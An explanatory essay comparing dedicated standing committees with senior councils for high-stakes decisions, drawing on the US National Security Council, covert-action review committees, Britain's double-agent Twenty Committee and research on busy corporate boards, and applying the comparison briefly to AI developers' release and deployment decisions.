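# Dedicated standing bodies for high-stakes decisions

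## What a standing decision body is and how it differs from a senior council

Organisations that do dangerous work repeatedly face certain kinds of decision, such as whether to launch, whether to halt a clinical trial, or whether to let a double agent give the enemy a true secret. Some assign all decisions of one kind to a standing decision body, a permanent committee whose only task is to make or rule on those decisions. Others leave them to a senior council, a group of top office-holders who decide many kinds of question together and whose main jobs are something else. Cabinets and company executive teams are senior councils.

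The U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees* describes standing committees as permanent and specialised in a subject, whereas select committees are created for a limited time to carry out one study or investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* lists 16 standing committees in the Senate and 20 in the House for 2025–2026. Senators who sit on these committees have many other duties, so a committee can be standing without being its members' main job.

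### Five properties

Five properties separate the two forms:

1. Permanence. The body exists before a case arrives and is still there afterwards.
2. Members' time. A full-time member is one whose main paid job is the work of the body. Everyone else lends it hours from another job.
3. A dedicated agenda, which is a list of business confined to one class of decisions, so that other matters cannot crowd it out.
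4. A secretariat: staff who work for the body itself, prepare its papers, check its information and follow up its decisions.
5. Power to decide. Some bodies decide and some only recommend. The strongest version is a power to stop, meaning authority to delay or halt an operation without the consent of those who run it.

A body's charter, the written document that sets its remit, members, powers and procedure, is where to look for all five features. A textbook standing decision body has all five, whereas a textbook senior council is permanent, often has a staff, and can use whatever power it has on any subject.

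Real bodies fit this distinction less neatly. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews safety at the sites where the US Department of Energy does its nuclear weapons work. Its founding law makes it permanent, gives it one subject, and lets it employ the equivalent of 130 full-time staff (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023). Its five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and none may work for the department or its contractors. They can subpoena witnesses and impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy, but they can only recommend safety measures. When the department builds a new facility, the board may not delay construction, either by acting or by failing to act. This is an example of a default rule, which settles whether an operation goes ahead or waits if a body does not decide in time.

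A body that is permanent in law can also lose the members it needs to act. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members for a quorum. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, and the acting chair's term expired that October. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, warned in 2025 that the board could fall to a single member and lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Board officials added that the Department of Energy might take letters from a depleted board less seriously.

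Bromley Smith, executive secretary of the National Security Council in the 1960s, describes other combinations in his 1988 history of the White House. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union had agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba, President Kennedy appointed a three-man committee to work full time on winding up the crisis. The committee was temporary and served as liaison between Washington and the negotiators in New York. Earlier that year the White House had started a "Standing Group" of deputies and agency heads, which was meant to be permanent and met weekly. Its members all had large jobs elsewhere, and it lasted eight months and 15 meetings. A committee can survive with part-time members, though. Britain's wartime Twenty Committee, which supervised double agents, also consisted of men with other posts.

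### The National Security Council and its layers

The US National Security Council is a useful example of a senior council because its layers are documented. Congress created it in 1947 to advise the president on foreign, military and domestic policy related to national security. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (Trump, 2025) sets out its current charter. The council has eleven members, including the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy, with three layers of committees below it.

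The Principals Committee is roughly the National Security Council without the president, and the National Security Advisor chairs it. Below it, the Deputies Committee brings together the second-in-command of each department. Its task is to make sure issues are properly analyzed before they go higher, and to monitor what happens to decisions afterwards. Policy coordination committees, made up mostly of assistant secretaries and chaired by council staff, do the day-to-day work and draft the options. They can also create working groups.

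A working body passes a decision to the senior council under a stated rule, a process called referral upward. The principals can settle a matter themselves only by consensus of the voting members present, and abstaining counts as agreement. One formal objection sends the matter to the full council. The principals also vote separately on whether it needs the president's attention, and one dissent on that vote also sends it up.

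On the five properties, the council is permanent, has part-time members, covers all of national security, has a real secretariat, and has no power to decide. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told a Senate subcommittee in 1961 that the council "is advisory only" and that the president decides. Its role therefore depends a good deal on whether a president chooses to use it. Treverton (2026), in *How the National Security Council typically functions to plan and fully assess*, recalled that the deputies met daily during both Bush administrations' wars in Iraq, while Lyndon Johnson debated Vietnam over Tuesday lunches that began with two cabinet secretaries.

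The charter has stayed in force since January 2025, but practice has moved away from it. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, relaying a CNN investigation, reported that council staff had been cut by more than half, from about 200. The Irish Times' *US attack on Iran shows Donald Trump’s preference for instinct over strategy* (2026) put the cut at two-thirds or more. Most of those who remained had no part in key decisions, according to The Straits Times' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had also been acting as National Security Advisor, and Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* that he formally took the second post in September 2026. Holding both posts is awkward because the council's staff, as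 Treverton describes the system, is supposed to be an honest broker between the State Department and the Pentagon.

Former officials told CNN they thought this had excluded military planners from the discussions before the 2026 war with Iran and led the administration to underestimate Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. The White House rejected the account. Two of the former officials granted that a smaller council can act faster in a crisis. This is one case, based largely on former officials' accounts, and another source doubted that the naval forces available could have changed Iran's mind about the strait. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the committees named in a charter make the decisions.

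### The Executive Committee of 1962

The National Security Council's most famous committee was temporary and grew out of an informal group of advisers. Photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba reached senior officials on the evening of 15 October 1962. From the next morning, the advisers spent four days drafting alternative responses, often at the State Department and without the president. On 22 October, Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, turned the group into the council's Executive Committee, or ExComm. He created it for "the current crisis", to meet at ten every morning "until further notice". He chaired it, and it had twelve other members.

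For about a month, ExComm had most of the features of a dedicated body. It met ten times in its first six days and 30 times in its first month, always on Cuba. Its members were department heads and advisers with other jobs, but they put that work aside during the crisis. It used the council's secretariat, with Smith keeping its notes and handling its papers. It could make decisions during its meetings because the president, the only person entitled to decide, was in the room.

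Kennedy had founded the committee for the Cuban crisis alone. He also brought it other questions, but he convened it less and less often once the crisis had passed. The History in Pieces list of meetings gives Brazil as the only subject on 11 December, and the Congo and South Asia alongside Cuba on 17 December. In 1963 the committee met five times, twice solely about NATO matters, and its last meeting was on 29 March.

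That August the secretaries of state and defense wanted to revive ExComm, but Bundy advised Kennedy against it. He wrote that ExComm was a good instrument for major decisions that cut across departments but not so good for lesser coordination. He added that it had "not proved effective at all" for forward planning, apart from the one extraordinary week in October.

| Body | Permanence | Members' time | Agenda | Secretariat | Power |
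|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Since 1947, by statute | Part-time | All of national security | Its own | Advises the president |
| ExComm | October 1962 to March 1963 | Part-time in form, daily at first | Cuba, later other subjects too | Borrowed from the council | President decided in the room |
| Standing Group of 1962 | Meant to last, met for eight months | Part-time, weekly | Broad | Borrowed from the council | Organised and monitored council business |
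| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | By statute, but short of members | Outside experts | Safety of defence nuclear sites | Its own, up to 130 staff | Recommends, cannot delay construction |

### The argument for a dedicated body

Senior people have little time, and a general agenda fills up with whatever is due that week, so decisions that are dangerous but seldom urgent tend to get pushed off it. Bundy joked in 1963 that his main contribution during the missile crisis had been to keep a lot of excellent advice from reaching the president, who would otherwise have had no time to think.

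In April 1963 he tried to fix the planning gap by reviving the Standing Group to look at problems "a little less ripe than today's required decisions", such as Cuba a year ahead. Smith records that it spent most of its time on papers already on their way to the president. Its meetings dwindled, and informal groups took over the work. Telling part-time members to think about the long run apparently did not keep them from being drawn into the week's business. A dedicated agenda is supposed to prevent this by leaving members nothing else to discuss.

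People who rule on the same kind of case many times learn what a normal one looks like, which assurances have proved worthless, and how their colleagues argue. The usual example of a group without this experience is the one behind the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, which Kennedy approved after 77 days in office. Bundy blamed the failure on advisers who did not know each other or the president well enough to speak plainly. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide who had private doubts, described how hard it was for a newcomer to raise them against cabinet secretaries and the Joint Chiefs. Eighteen months later, several of the same men handled the missile crisis far better, although ExComm was also an improvised group. Smith himself thought the lack of a formal system had little to do with the Bay of Pigs decision. Between the two crises, particular people had gained experience. A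 permanent body helps only to the extent that it keeps such people and a record of their cases in one place.

The last step is ownership, which means making it somebody's job to notice that the question is open and push it to an answer. Smith blamed the first Standing Group's listlessness on a State Department representative who gave it no driving support. The State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 280* records that when Johnson wanted a small committee to manage policy and operations in South Vietnam in 1964, he named one official, William Sullivan, as chairman and put him directly under the secretary of state. A committee can exist without an owner. Kennedy abolished the Operations Coordinating Board, an eight-member body inherited from Eisenhower, and Bundy explained that no member had authority over any other, so the board had no authority unless its members were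 unanimous.

### The argument for the senior council

In November 1962, as the missile crisis was winding down, Dwight Eisenhower argued instead that the full council should meet every week with fixed members, so that the president could hear his chief advisers disagree in front of one another. He said single-purpose committees often lacked staff and often failed to coordinate with work on related problems outside their remit.

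The second complaint is the central one. Delaying or stopping something costs money, loses time and lets a rival gain ground, but a body with one subject sees mainly the risks of going ahead. It may be too cautious, since it answers for accidents and not for delay. It may also be too pliable if its members know that someone else will weigh the effects of delay and overrule them. A senior council considers the risks of going ahead and the effects of delay together.

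A senior council can also commit the whole organisation. If the secretary of defense agrees to something in the room, the Pentagon is committed, whereas somebody still has to persuade the Pentagon after a committee of specialists agrees. Bundy left the secretaries of state and defense off his 1963 committee because neither could speak there without "engaging the whole weight of a great advisory department". Their absence probably let members talk more freely, but it also lowered the committee's standing. The treasury secretary was uneasy about sitting with other departments' deputies, and his under secretary took the seat.

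The usual criticism of senior councils is that they are slow and that disagreements are removed from papers before the council sees them. Bundy told Kennedy that Eisenhower's system meant reviewing papers "laboriously ground forward by a third-level bureaucracy" in meetings of 30 or 40 people. Obama's staff had much the same complaint half a century later.

Nobody in this dispute had a controlled comparison. Bundy and Eisenhower were each defending arrangements they had built, and Smith had worked for the council throughout. Each argument also depends on the kind of decision being made. A standing body accumulates knowledge only if cases recur and resemble one another, and a senior council's wide view is useful only if the decision has large consequences outside the specialists' subject.

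### The decisions AI developers face

Companies that build the most capable AI systems must assign responsibility for at least four recurring decisions. The first is whether to start a large training run, which commits a great deal of money and computing power to a model whose abilities nobody can fully know in advance. The second is whether to deploy a model internally, which means using it inside the company before or without public release. Staff may give the model access to code and computers before any outsider has examined it. The third and most visible is whether to release a model, which the company cannot undo if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The fourth is how to respond to an incident, such as a theft or a model doing something harmful in use, when the company may have hours to decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model. Many developers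 have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The decision may belong to a board committee made up of company directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, or to a management committee of executives and staff. It may also stay with the chief executive and the heads of department, who in effect form a senior council.

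## Deciding whether a class of decisions needs its own body

A standing decision body takes its members' time and takes decisions away from people who already make them, so an organisation needs a good reason to set one up. Six questions about the decisions it would make cover most of what matters. Nobody has tested these questions against bodies that succeeded and failed, so they are a checklist rather than a scoring system.

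### Six questions

1. How often does the decision recur? Last year's cases are the place to start counting. A senior council can hold an extra meeting for two or three cases a year, and a specialised committee with so few would never build up experience. Several dozen cases will either fill the council's agenda or get a few minutes each.
2. How much specialist knowledge does it take? Lay members can decide well if somebody independent of a proposal can explain it to them. They struggle when the only people who understand the proposal are the ones making it. The committee that reviewed the CIA's secret operations in the 1950s had this problem. According to the U.S. State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, members from other agencies often could not judge whether a project was feasible, so the initiative stayed with the CIA.
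3. How fast must it be made? A council that meets monthly cannot make a decision that is due tomorrow, but a standing body with members on call can. If there are only minutes to spare, no committee is quick enough, and the person on duty has to act under rules agreed beforehand.
4. Can it be undone? If a mistake is cheap to reverse, it is usually better to let managers decide and to check a sample of their decisions afterwards. Approval in advance is worth the delay when the harm would be permanent.
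5. How secret is it? Secrecy favours a small, fixed group, because every extra adviser is another possible leak. It also keeps out the people who might have noticed a mistake, so a secret body needs stronger checks of its own.
6. Does it conflict with the organisation's main business? Executives whose pay and standing depend on going ahead are badly placed to judge whether to stop, and giving them more meeting time does not help.

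The first test is whether the decisions recur, because a standing body needs cases to decide. If they do, the best reasons to move them out of the senior council are that they are irreversible and that they conflict with the main business. The need for specialist knowledge and speed has more bearing on who sits on the body and how often it meets, and sometimes better staff for the existing council would meet both needs. A decision that is frequent and technical but easy to reverse probably needs a competent manager rather than a committee.

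### The attention arithmetic

The time a body can give each item is easy to estimate:

minutes per item = (meetings a year × hours per meeting × 60) ÷ items a year

A board that holds eight six-hour meetings a year, with 20 items at each, has 18 minutes per item. The hours and the number of items are assumptions, but eight meetings is realistic. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found that the boards of 508 large American companies met 7.56 times a year on average. A committee that meets for three hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and considers 100 items in that time has 90 minutes per item.

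| Arrangement | Meeting hours a year | Items a year | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, eight six-hour meetings | 48 | 160 | 18 |
| The same board with 100 more items | 48 | 260 | 11 |
| Weekly committee, three hours | 150 | 100 | 90 |
| Monthly committee, two hours | 24 | 100 | 14 |

The board could not match the weekly committee by managing its agenda better, because giving those 100 decisions 90 minutes each would take 150 hours, about three times as long as the board meets in a year. But the monthly committee has less time per item than the board had, so a separate committee helps only if its members spend enough time on the decisions. Five people meeting weekly would spend a combined 750 hours a year in meetings, plus reading time.

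The same calculation also shows which decisions do not need their own body. Four cases a year at 90 minutes each take six hours, or one extra board meeting.

These averages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a good chair gets through routine items in a minute or two and saves an hour for the hard one. They also don't measure whether people with more time oversee better, and most of the evidence on that comes from research on company directors.

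### Evidence from overstretched directors

Fich and Shivdasani used yearly data from 1989 to 1995. They defined outside directors as busy if they sat on three or more boards, and a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. About a fifth of the boards were busy. Their regressions compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. Having a busy board was associated with a market-to-book ratio (the company's market value relative to its value in the accounts) about 0.04 lower and a return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower. They did not consider the effect on return on assets particularly large.

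The result on dismissals is more relevant here, because firing a chief executive means overruling the person who runs the company. When return on assets fell by 50% relative to the industry, the chance of a forced departure rose by 3.52 percentage points if the outside directors were not busy, and by 0.59 points if they were. The sample contained only 58 forced departures, so these figures are uncertain.

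Talented people get more offers, so the busy directors in such comparisons may differ from others in ways unrelated to their workload. The results also depend on how researchers measure busyness. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average number of seats per director, the link with company value was no longer significant. *Going Overboard?* traced the disagreements between earlier studies to their samples and methods, and found a negative association overall.

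*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses directors' deaths to separate the effect of a director's workload from the effect of talent. When an independent director of company A dies, colleagues who shared a committee with that director have to take over some of the work. One of them may also sit on the board of company B, where nothing else has changed. If company B's shares then fall, the likely reason is that its director now has less time for it. The paper compares companies like B with others linked to company A through directors who had not shared a committee with the person who died.

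The sample includes 633 such deaths between 1988 and 2007 and 2,551 linked companies. After a sudden death, shares in linked companies fell by 1.55% on average where the shared director had picked up extra committee work. Shares in the comparison group rose by 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the difference was 1.74 percentage points. The drop was larger when the link ran through an audit committee, probably the most time-consuming kind. The effect was similar but somewhat larger after the deaths of 189 chief executives.

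Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' earnings reports became less reliable afterwards and that their chief executives extracted more for themselves, which suggests that the directors were watching less closely. So if a new committee is made up of existing directors who keep all their current duties, their other work may suffer.

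Other research supports this. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, studied companies whose directors also held seats in unrelated industries that were hit by shocks. The distracted directors attended significantly fewer meetings, and their companies became less active and lost value. *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* found more damage where the preoccupied directors held important monitoring roles. Stein and Zhao noted that about a third of the new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in 2018 were top executives elsewhere, who presumably put their own employer first when it is doing badly. A senior council has the same weakness, because its members' departments may well be in trouble in the week a dangerous decision is due.

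The main contrary result concerns young companies. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2011), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, found that 49% of newly listed companies backed by venture capital had busy boards, and found no evidence that these boards did harm. Busy boards were associated with higher value where they expected experienced directors to be most useful. The published version, *Are busy boards detrimental?* (2013), found the benefit in all but the most established firms. Bilney (2013), in a digest also titled *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, noted that their study covered American companies listed between 1996 and 2008, and that they could not reproduce the harmful effect even among larger firms without venture backing.

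Field and colleagues argue that busy directors may be worse monitors but make excellent advisers, because they have more experience and better contacts. New companies need advice most. This explains much of the disagreement, though not the failure to reproduce the effect in larger firms. A body that rules on dangerous operations mostly monitors, so the death study seems the better guide for it. A young company that drives away its busiest directors could still lose advice it cannot easily replace.

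Newer work looks at what directors do as well as how many seats they hold. *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness* covers more than 3,000 American boards from 1999 to 2023. Its researchers, Shelby Gai and J. Yo-Jud Cheng, explained the work in the Journal of Management Studies' *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?*. Oversight tended to be weaker when directors held more leadership roles or sat on the same kind of committee at several companies, and stronger when they served on a mix of committees. These are associations, but they count somewhat against the idea that people oversee best when they do only one thing. Freeing members from other jobs is different from confining them to a single type of question.

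Companies have mostly responded by limiting how many board seats a director can hold. *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies* (Tonello, 2025) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing such a limit rose from 68% in 2020 to 86% in 2025. But a director with one seat is still part-time. *Busy Boards, Delegated Decision‐Making, and Misreporting* (Ramchandani and Lilge, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a busy board is likely to hand a decision that is formally its own to the chief executive, while a board with more time is likely to keep it. If that is right, an organisation that leaves dangerous decisions with an overloaded council may in practice be leaving them with the people who run the operation.

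All of this research measures company value or the quality of corporate governance rather than accidents avoided. It gives decent support to the claim that overloaded overseers oversee less well. It is harder to establish whether a separate body would do better. One useful case is a body that had a single subject and still struggled to give it enough attention.

### How the United States approved covert action

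Covert action means operations intended to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. It includes propaganda, payments to political parties, sabotage and support for guerrillas. In the early Cold War the CIA's director could approve such projects alone, and approved 81 between 1949 and 1952. A December 1955 directive brought in representatives of the president and of the secretaries of state and defense, who became known as the Special Group. The Johnson administration renamed the group the 303 Committee in 1964, after a book made the old name public, and Nixon replaced it with the 40 Committee in 1970.

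Covert action was a strong candidate for its own body under the six questions. Cases came up constantly, were hard for outsiders to assess, and could not be taken back once exposed. They were also extremely secret, and the agency that proposed them would also carry them out. The government created a permanent committee for them but filled it with people who had large jobs elsewhere. Under Kennedy, McGeorge Bundy chaired the committee, and its members included the deputy secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

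According to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that reported in 1976, the CIA's director decided whether a proposal was sensitive or expensive enough to need the reviewing committee's approval. That committee's members then received a memorandum on the proposal's aims, cost, risks and alternatives, normally at least 72 hours before they met, and a CIA division chief usually presented the proposal. They could approve, change or reject it. They normally approved proposals involving continuing payments for a year at most.

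For a while this worked reasonably well. The Special Group met infrequently until 1959 and weekly after that. It approved 163 projects under Kennedy (a total that may include renewals), or slightly more than one a week, so it should have had time to discuss them. According to a 1967 CIA memorandum, members questioned and amended proposals, refused some, and occasionally ordered operations over the director's objections.

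Most projects, however, never reached the committee. The U.S. Senate inquiry cited a CIA study of 550 existing projects, of which the Special Group had separately approved 86 (16%) between January and December 1962. The inquiry's own review of several thousand projects since 1961 found that 14% were considered case by case. In its 1972 manual, the CIA gave a higher figure, about a quarter, and argued that the share was low because of how the agency counted projects. The agency might list each media contact in a propaganda campaign as a separate project, while the committee ruled on the campaign as a whole.

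That defence is fair up to a point, since it would be silly to have the deputy secretary of defense approve every planted newspaper article. But the CIA chose what to submit, and until March 1963 it had no precise criteria. Small projects could also turn into dangerous ones. The CIA recruited one agent, code-named QJ/WIN, to spot people with criminal connections in Europe, and later considered using the agent in a programme to develop an assassination capability.

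The 40 Committee met regularly in Nixon's first years but then held fewer and fewer formal meetings. Couriers carried proposals to the members, who voted by telephone. The Church Committee found that these "telephone concurrences", quick checks with little discussion, had become the rule. Meetings declined partly because there were fewer new projects, and members still met when something large came up, including nine times about Angola between 22 January and 11 December 1975. A working group on Angola met 24 times in about five months, while the full National Security Council met once.

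A telephone vote is probably good enough for renewing a small subsidy that nobody disputes, but it is a poor way to conduct a review meant to reopen the question. From 1970 the committee had to review annually every operation it had approved, and the inquiry concluded that it often did this by telephone as well. Some operations lingered for 20 to 25 years. The president could also always bypass the committee, as Nixon did in 1970 when he told the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile.

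President Ford's order of February 1976 addressed some of these problems. It replaced the 40 Committee with an Operations Advisory Group that included the secretaries of state and defense themselves. The new group had to hold formal meetings attended by all members or their representatives, and to send the president its recommendations and any dissents. But it could conduct its periodic reviews of existing operations without a formal meeting, so part of the old problem remained.

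### When a separate body is a mistake

If decisions are rare, a permanent body mostly waits, and its members lose interest or find other business. A temporary group under an existing committee, like the one on Angola, is usually better. Somebody should have the standing job of convening these groups and keeping their records, so that each new group does not start from nothing.

A new body can also duplicate work that people already do elsewhere. In November 1971 the Nixon administration formed the National Security Council Intelligence Committee to make the intelligence agencies more responsive to policymakers. It met twice before President Ford abolished it in 1976. It had some results, including brief alert notices that officials could not easily overlook. But its members were busy deputies who knew little about intelligence, and one of its first tasks was to produce an intelligence manual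 for them. Policymakers and intelligence officials already met almost daily on other committees and passed on requests there.

Duplication is more harmful when both bodies can approve proposals. In 1962 the Kennedy administration added two more special groups, one for counter-insurgency and one for its campaign against Fidel Castro. The counter-insurgency group received some operations that might earlier have gone to the original Special Group. Dividing cases this way makes it easier for a proposal to reach the friendlier reviewers, and harder for anyone to see all the cases together. If a committee already sees most of the cases, giving it more hours and better staff is likely to be cheaper than creating a second one.

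The worst mistake is to create a body that makes everyone else less careful. The Senate inquiry found no sign that the National Security Council had approved the CIA's specific assassination projects, but several senior CIA officials testified that the projects fell within general policy approved at that level. Because an approval system existed, they could treat a broad decision as permission for something the Council's members had apparently never considered.

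Other checks can weaken too. The government's budget office had to agree before the CIA drew on its reserve fund, and it examined each request carefully. But much of the money was for operations that the 40 Committee had already approved, and the budget office had no seat there. Its officials were often objecting to a policy that was already settled.

People outside a committee also tend to assume that its members have seen the important evidence, even when they haven't. The Pike Committee, the House counterpart of the Senate inquiry, reported on the Watch Committee, a joint body of the intelligence agencies that was supposed to warn of attacks. In the days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, secrecy rules kept clandestine reports on Arab plans from some of its members, and the committee did not discuss the reports at its meetings. According to the record of a special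 meeting dated 7 October, after the war had begun, the committee still found "no hard evidence" of a major coordinated offensive.

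## Dividing decisions between the senior council and the working committee

A new working committee rarely replaces the senior council, so someone has to write down which decisions the committee makes alone, which it must refer to the council, and who decides when people disagree about where a decision belongs. A committee that refers too little makes choices that only the council can answer for, while one that refers too much adds a stage without reducing the council's work. Britain's handling of double agents in the Second World War is an unusually well-documented example. The system ran fairly smoothly for more than three years before its members faced a question they had no rule for.

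### The W Board and the Twenty Committee

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, turned 120 captured German spies into double agents who reported to Germany under its control, according to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*. A double agent whom the Germans trusted could mislead them about something important, such as the site of an invasion. To earn that trust, the agent had to send true information for months or years, and some of it could get people killed. MI5 could not judge alone what was safe to give away, because most of the secrets belonged to the armed services and other departments.

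The senior council for this work was the W Board, which first met on 30 September 1940. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) lists its original members as the directors of naval, military and air intelligence, the head of MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and the head of the MI5 division that handled double agents. The members were too senior to supervise agents day to day, so they set up a subcommittee called the Twenty Committee, after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross.

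J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian working for MI5, chaired the Twenty Committee and wrote his book in 1945 as an internal report. The first meeting included representatives of the War Office, the headquarters of Home Forces, air and naval intelligence, MI6, an Air Ministry department that built dummy airfields, and the Home Defence Executive, which organised the defence of Britain against attack. Deception planners and officers from the Allied invasion headquarters joined later. The committee met 226 times between 2 January 1941 and 10 May 1945, almost every week. The last volume of its minutes, in The National Archives' *Formation and minutes of the Twenty Committee*, ends on the day of the final meeting.

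| Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Sending the agent code-named Snow to Lisbon, February 1941 | W Board |
| Acts of sabotage, from September 1941 | W Board in principle, then one named member |
| What to tell the officer in charge of deception, October 1941 | W Board |
| Whether a particular fact could go to the enemy | Members of the Twenty Committee, for the departments they represented |
| Taking on a new agent | MI5, with its director general's approval |
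| An agent's money, housing and daily messages | MI5 case officer |

The Board ruled on policy fairly often at first, but left more and more to the committee as it became satisfied with the work. Its ruling on sabotage shows how a council can delegate without losing control. The Board stopped asking to see each case, on condition that Sir Findlater Stewart, the member who looked after civilian interests, agreed.

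### Clearing a true report for the enemy

Most of the committee's work was deciding which facts could go to the enemy. Masterman's first rule was that no message should go without written approval from a competent authority. If the Germans asked an agent about the aerodrome at Northolt, near London, the agent or a stand-in went to look at it as a real spy would have to, so that the report contained only what a spy could plausibly find out. MI5's double-agent section drafted the message and submitted it to the Air Ministry, which might well cross out three-quarters of it. The section then filled the gaps with invented material, which also needed approval.

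The intelligence directors on the W Board were responsible for these approvals, and their representatives on the committee gave them on the directors' behalf. At first nobody could approve the release of civilian secrets. In February 1941 Findlater Stewart, who chaired the Home Defence Executive, arranged a meeting between the Board and Sir John Anderson, a senior minister. Findlater Stewart then joined the Board and became the approving authority for all the civilian departments. A working committee can decide alone only if its members have authority over the secrets it releases, so filling this gap early probably avoided a great many referrals.

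Masterman thought the responsibility should lie as high up as possible. He also thought it arguable that one person acting for the Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces) should have had the power to approve or veto every message once the agents were taking part in large deceptions.

### A boundary that nobody had settled

Masterman called the arrangement "institutionally unsound" and wrote that the committee never received a charter or even a directive. HistoryNet, however, quotes initial instructions for the committee to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information". The two accounts may be compatible, since such an instruction sets a purpose without establishing who is in charge.

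MI5 and the Board never resolved their disagreement over who should decide how to use the agents. MI5's director general had appointed Masterman, who answered to him, but the committee was formally part of the Board. In October 1941 MI5 told the Board that it and MI6 were normally the best judges of how to use the agents. In March 1942 Findlater Stewart wrote that the Board gave general direction and the committee managed the agents from day to day.

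The lack of a written boundary between the council and the committee hardly mattered in practice. The committee voted only once in four and a half years, when MI5's own representatives disagreed with each other, and it always accepted MI5's proposals, often with amendments. Some early friction between MI5 and MI6 ended when MI6 sent a different representative. Masterman, who was describing his own committee, explained that good people make bad institutions good. The committee's review was real, since members cut individual messages heavily, although never turning down the main proposer can be a sign of a weak committee. The members also all wanted to defeat Germany without losing the agents. An organisation whose members gain or lose by each decision can't count on a shared aim like that, so it needs the boundary in writing.

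### The flying bombs

The Board's members had also kept the secret from most of the people above them. When MI5 and MI6 proposed the system in 1940, the air force's director of intelligence argued that only those two services and the three directors should know of it. He thought higher authorities would not use the agents properly and might shrink from the responsibility. The others generally agreed. This secrecy protected the system, but it meant that ministers played little part in it until they faced a very hard decision.

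In June 1944 Germany began to attack London with V-1 flying bombs and asked its agents where they were landing. *London under attack* (Burri 2016) uses government files to reconstruct what followed. The bombs were falling short of central London. Their average point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles south-east of Charing Cross, though Masterman puts most of them two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. Findlater Stewart proposed that the agents report selectively, so that the Germans would think the bombs were overshooting and shorten their range. That would move the average point of impact about six miles further south-east, into less crowded districts.

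Officials estimated that this would save 2,200 lives a month compared with giving the Germans an accurate picture, and 1,600 compared with letting them think they were on target. By these estimates, letting them think they were on target would have saved about 600 lives a month compared with telling them the truth.

The Chiefs of Staff were in favour, reasoning that the bombs had to fall somewhere, but the War Cabinet refused. Ministers felt that the government had no right to authorise something that would bring heavier casualties to parts of south London, and that if it became known "their position would be indefensible". They asked instead for reports that would only confuse the enemy. The files date that request to 28 July and the estimate of lives to 2 August, so ministers may have refused before seeing the figures. Their reasons appear in a document of 3 August.

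Burri thinks the best case for the ministers is that a government owes all its citizens equal protection, and redirecting the bombs would have knowingly placed the burden on some of them. But confusing the Germans would also have endangered some people who would otherwise have been safe. The only difference is that it would have been harder to predict who they would be. Burri concludes that the ministers gave equality too much weight and that redirection was the better choice. Even so, the ministers, unlike the intelligence directors, would have had to defend that choice in public.

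Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. In a widely repeated version, the Cabinet learned of the deception on 15 August and ruled against it, but R. V. Jones, a scientific intelligence adviser, carried on because no written order to stop came. Documents from July and early August show that ministers knew of the deception before then. Masterman writes that the Chiefs of Staff resubmitted the plan and that the deception staff received a directive "in somewhat grudging terms" in mid-August. The directive told them to keep confirming the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen their range and, "within limits", to strengthen that belief.

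The directive reads like a compromise, closer to letting the Germans think they were on target than to the original plan. Someone could have chosen to call it a refusal, which may explain some of the disagreement. Masterman's version of the outcome deserves more weight because he had access to the documents within about a year of the events, though he was on the side that wanted the plan approved.

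The deception went further after Germany began firing V-2 rockets in September 1944. The agents reported real hits in central London but gave them the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. In the four weeks to 17 February 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. Masterman mentions no new ruling by ministers on the rockets. After the war, a scientist estimated how many more people would have died if the average had been five miles further west, and Masterman credited the agents with a full share in saving "many thousands of lives". But the scientist did not know about the deception and had attributed the Germans' aim to their own miscalculation, so the estimate shows how many lives were at stake, not how much the agents contributed.

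Ministers were the right people to decide this, but they were not asked until the attacks had been going on for weeks, and the agents had to tell the Germans something in the meantime. The committee had heard about possible rocket attacks in July 1943, almost a year before the first flying bomb. At the beginning of 1944 it already had an agreed policy on what agents should say about air raids. Somebody could have asked ministers then whether agents might steer an attack from one district to another. Masterman admits that he and his colleagues had not at first thought of the new weapons as a subject for deception.

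### The War Cabinet and the X Committee

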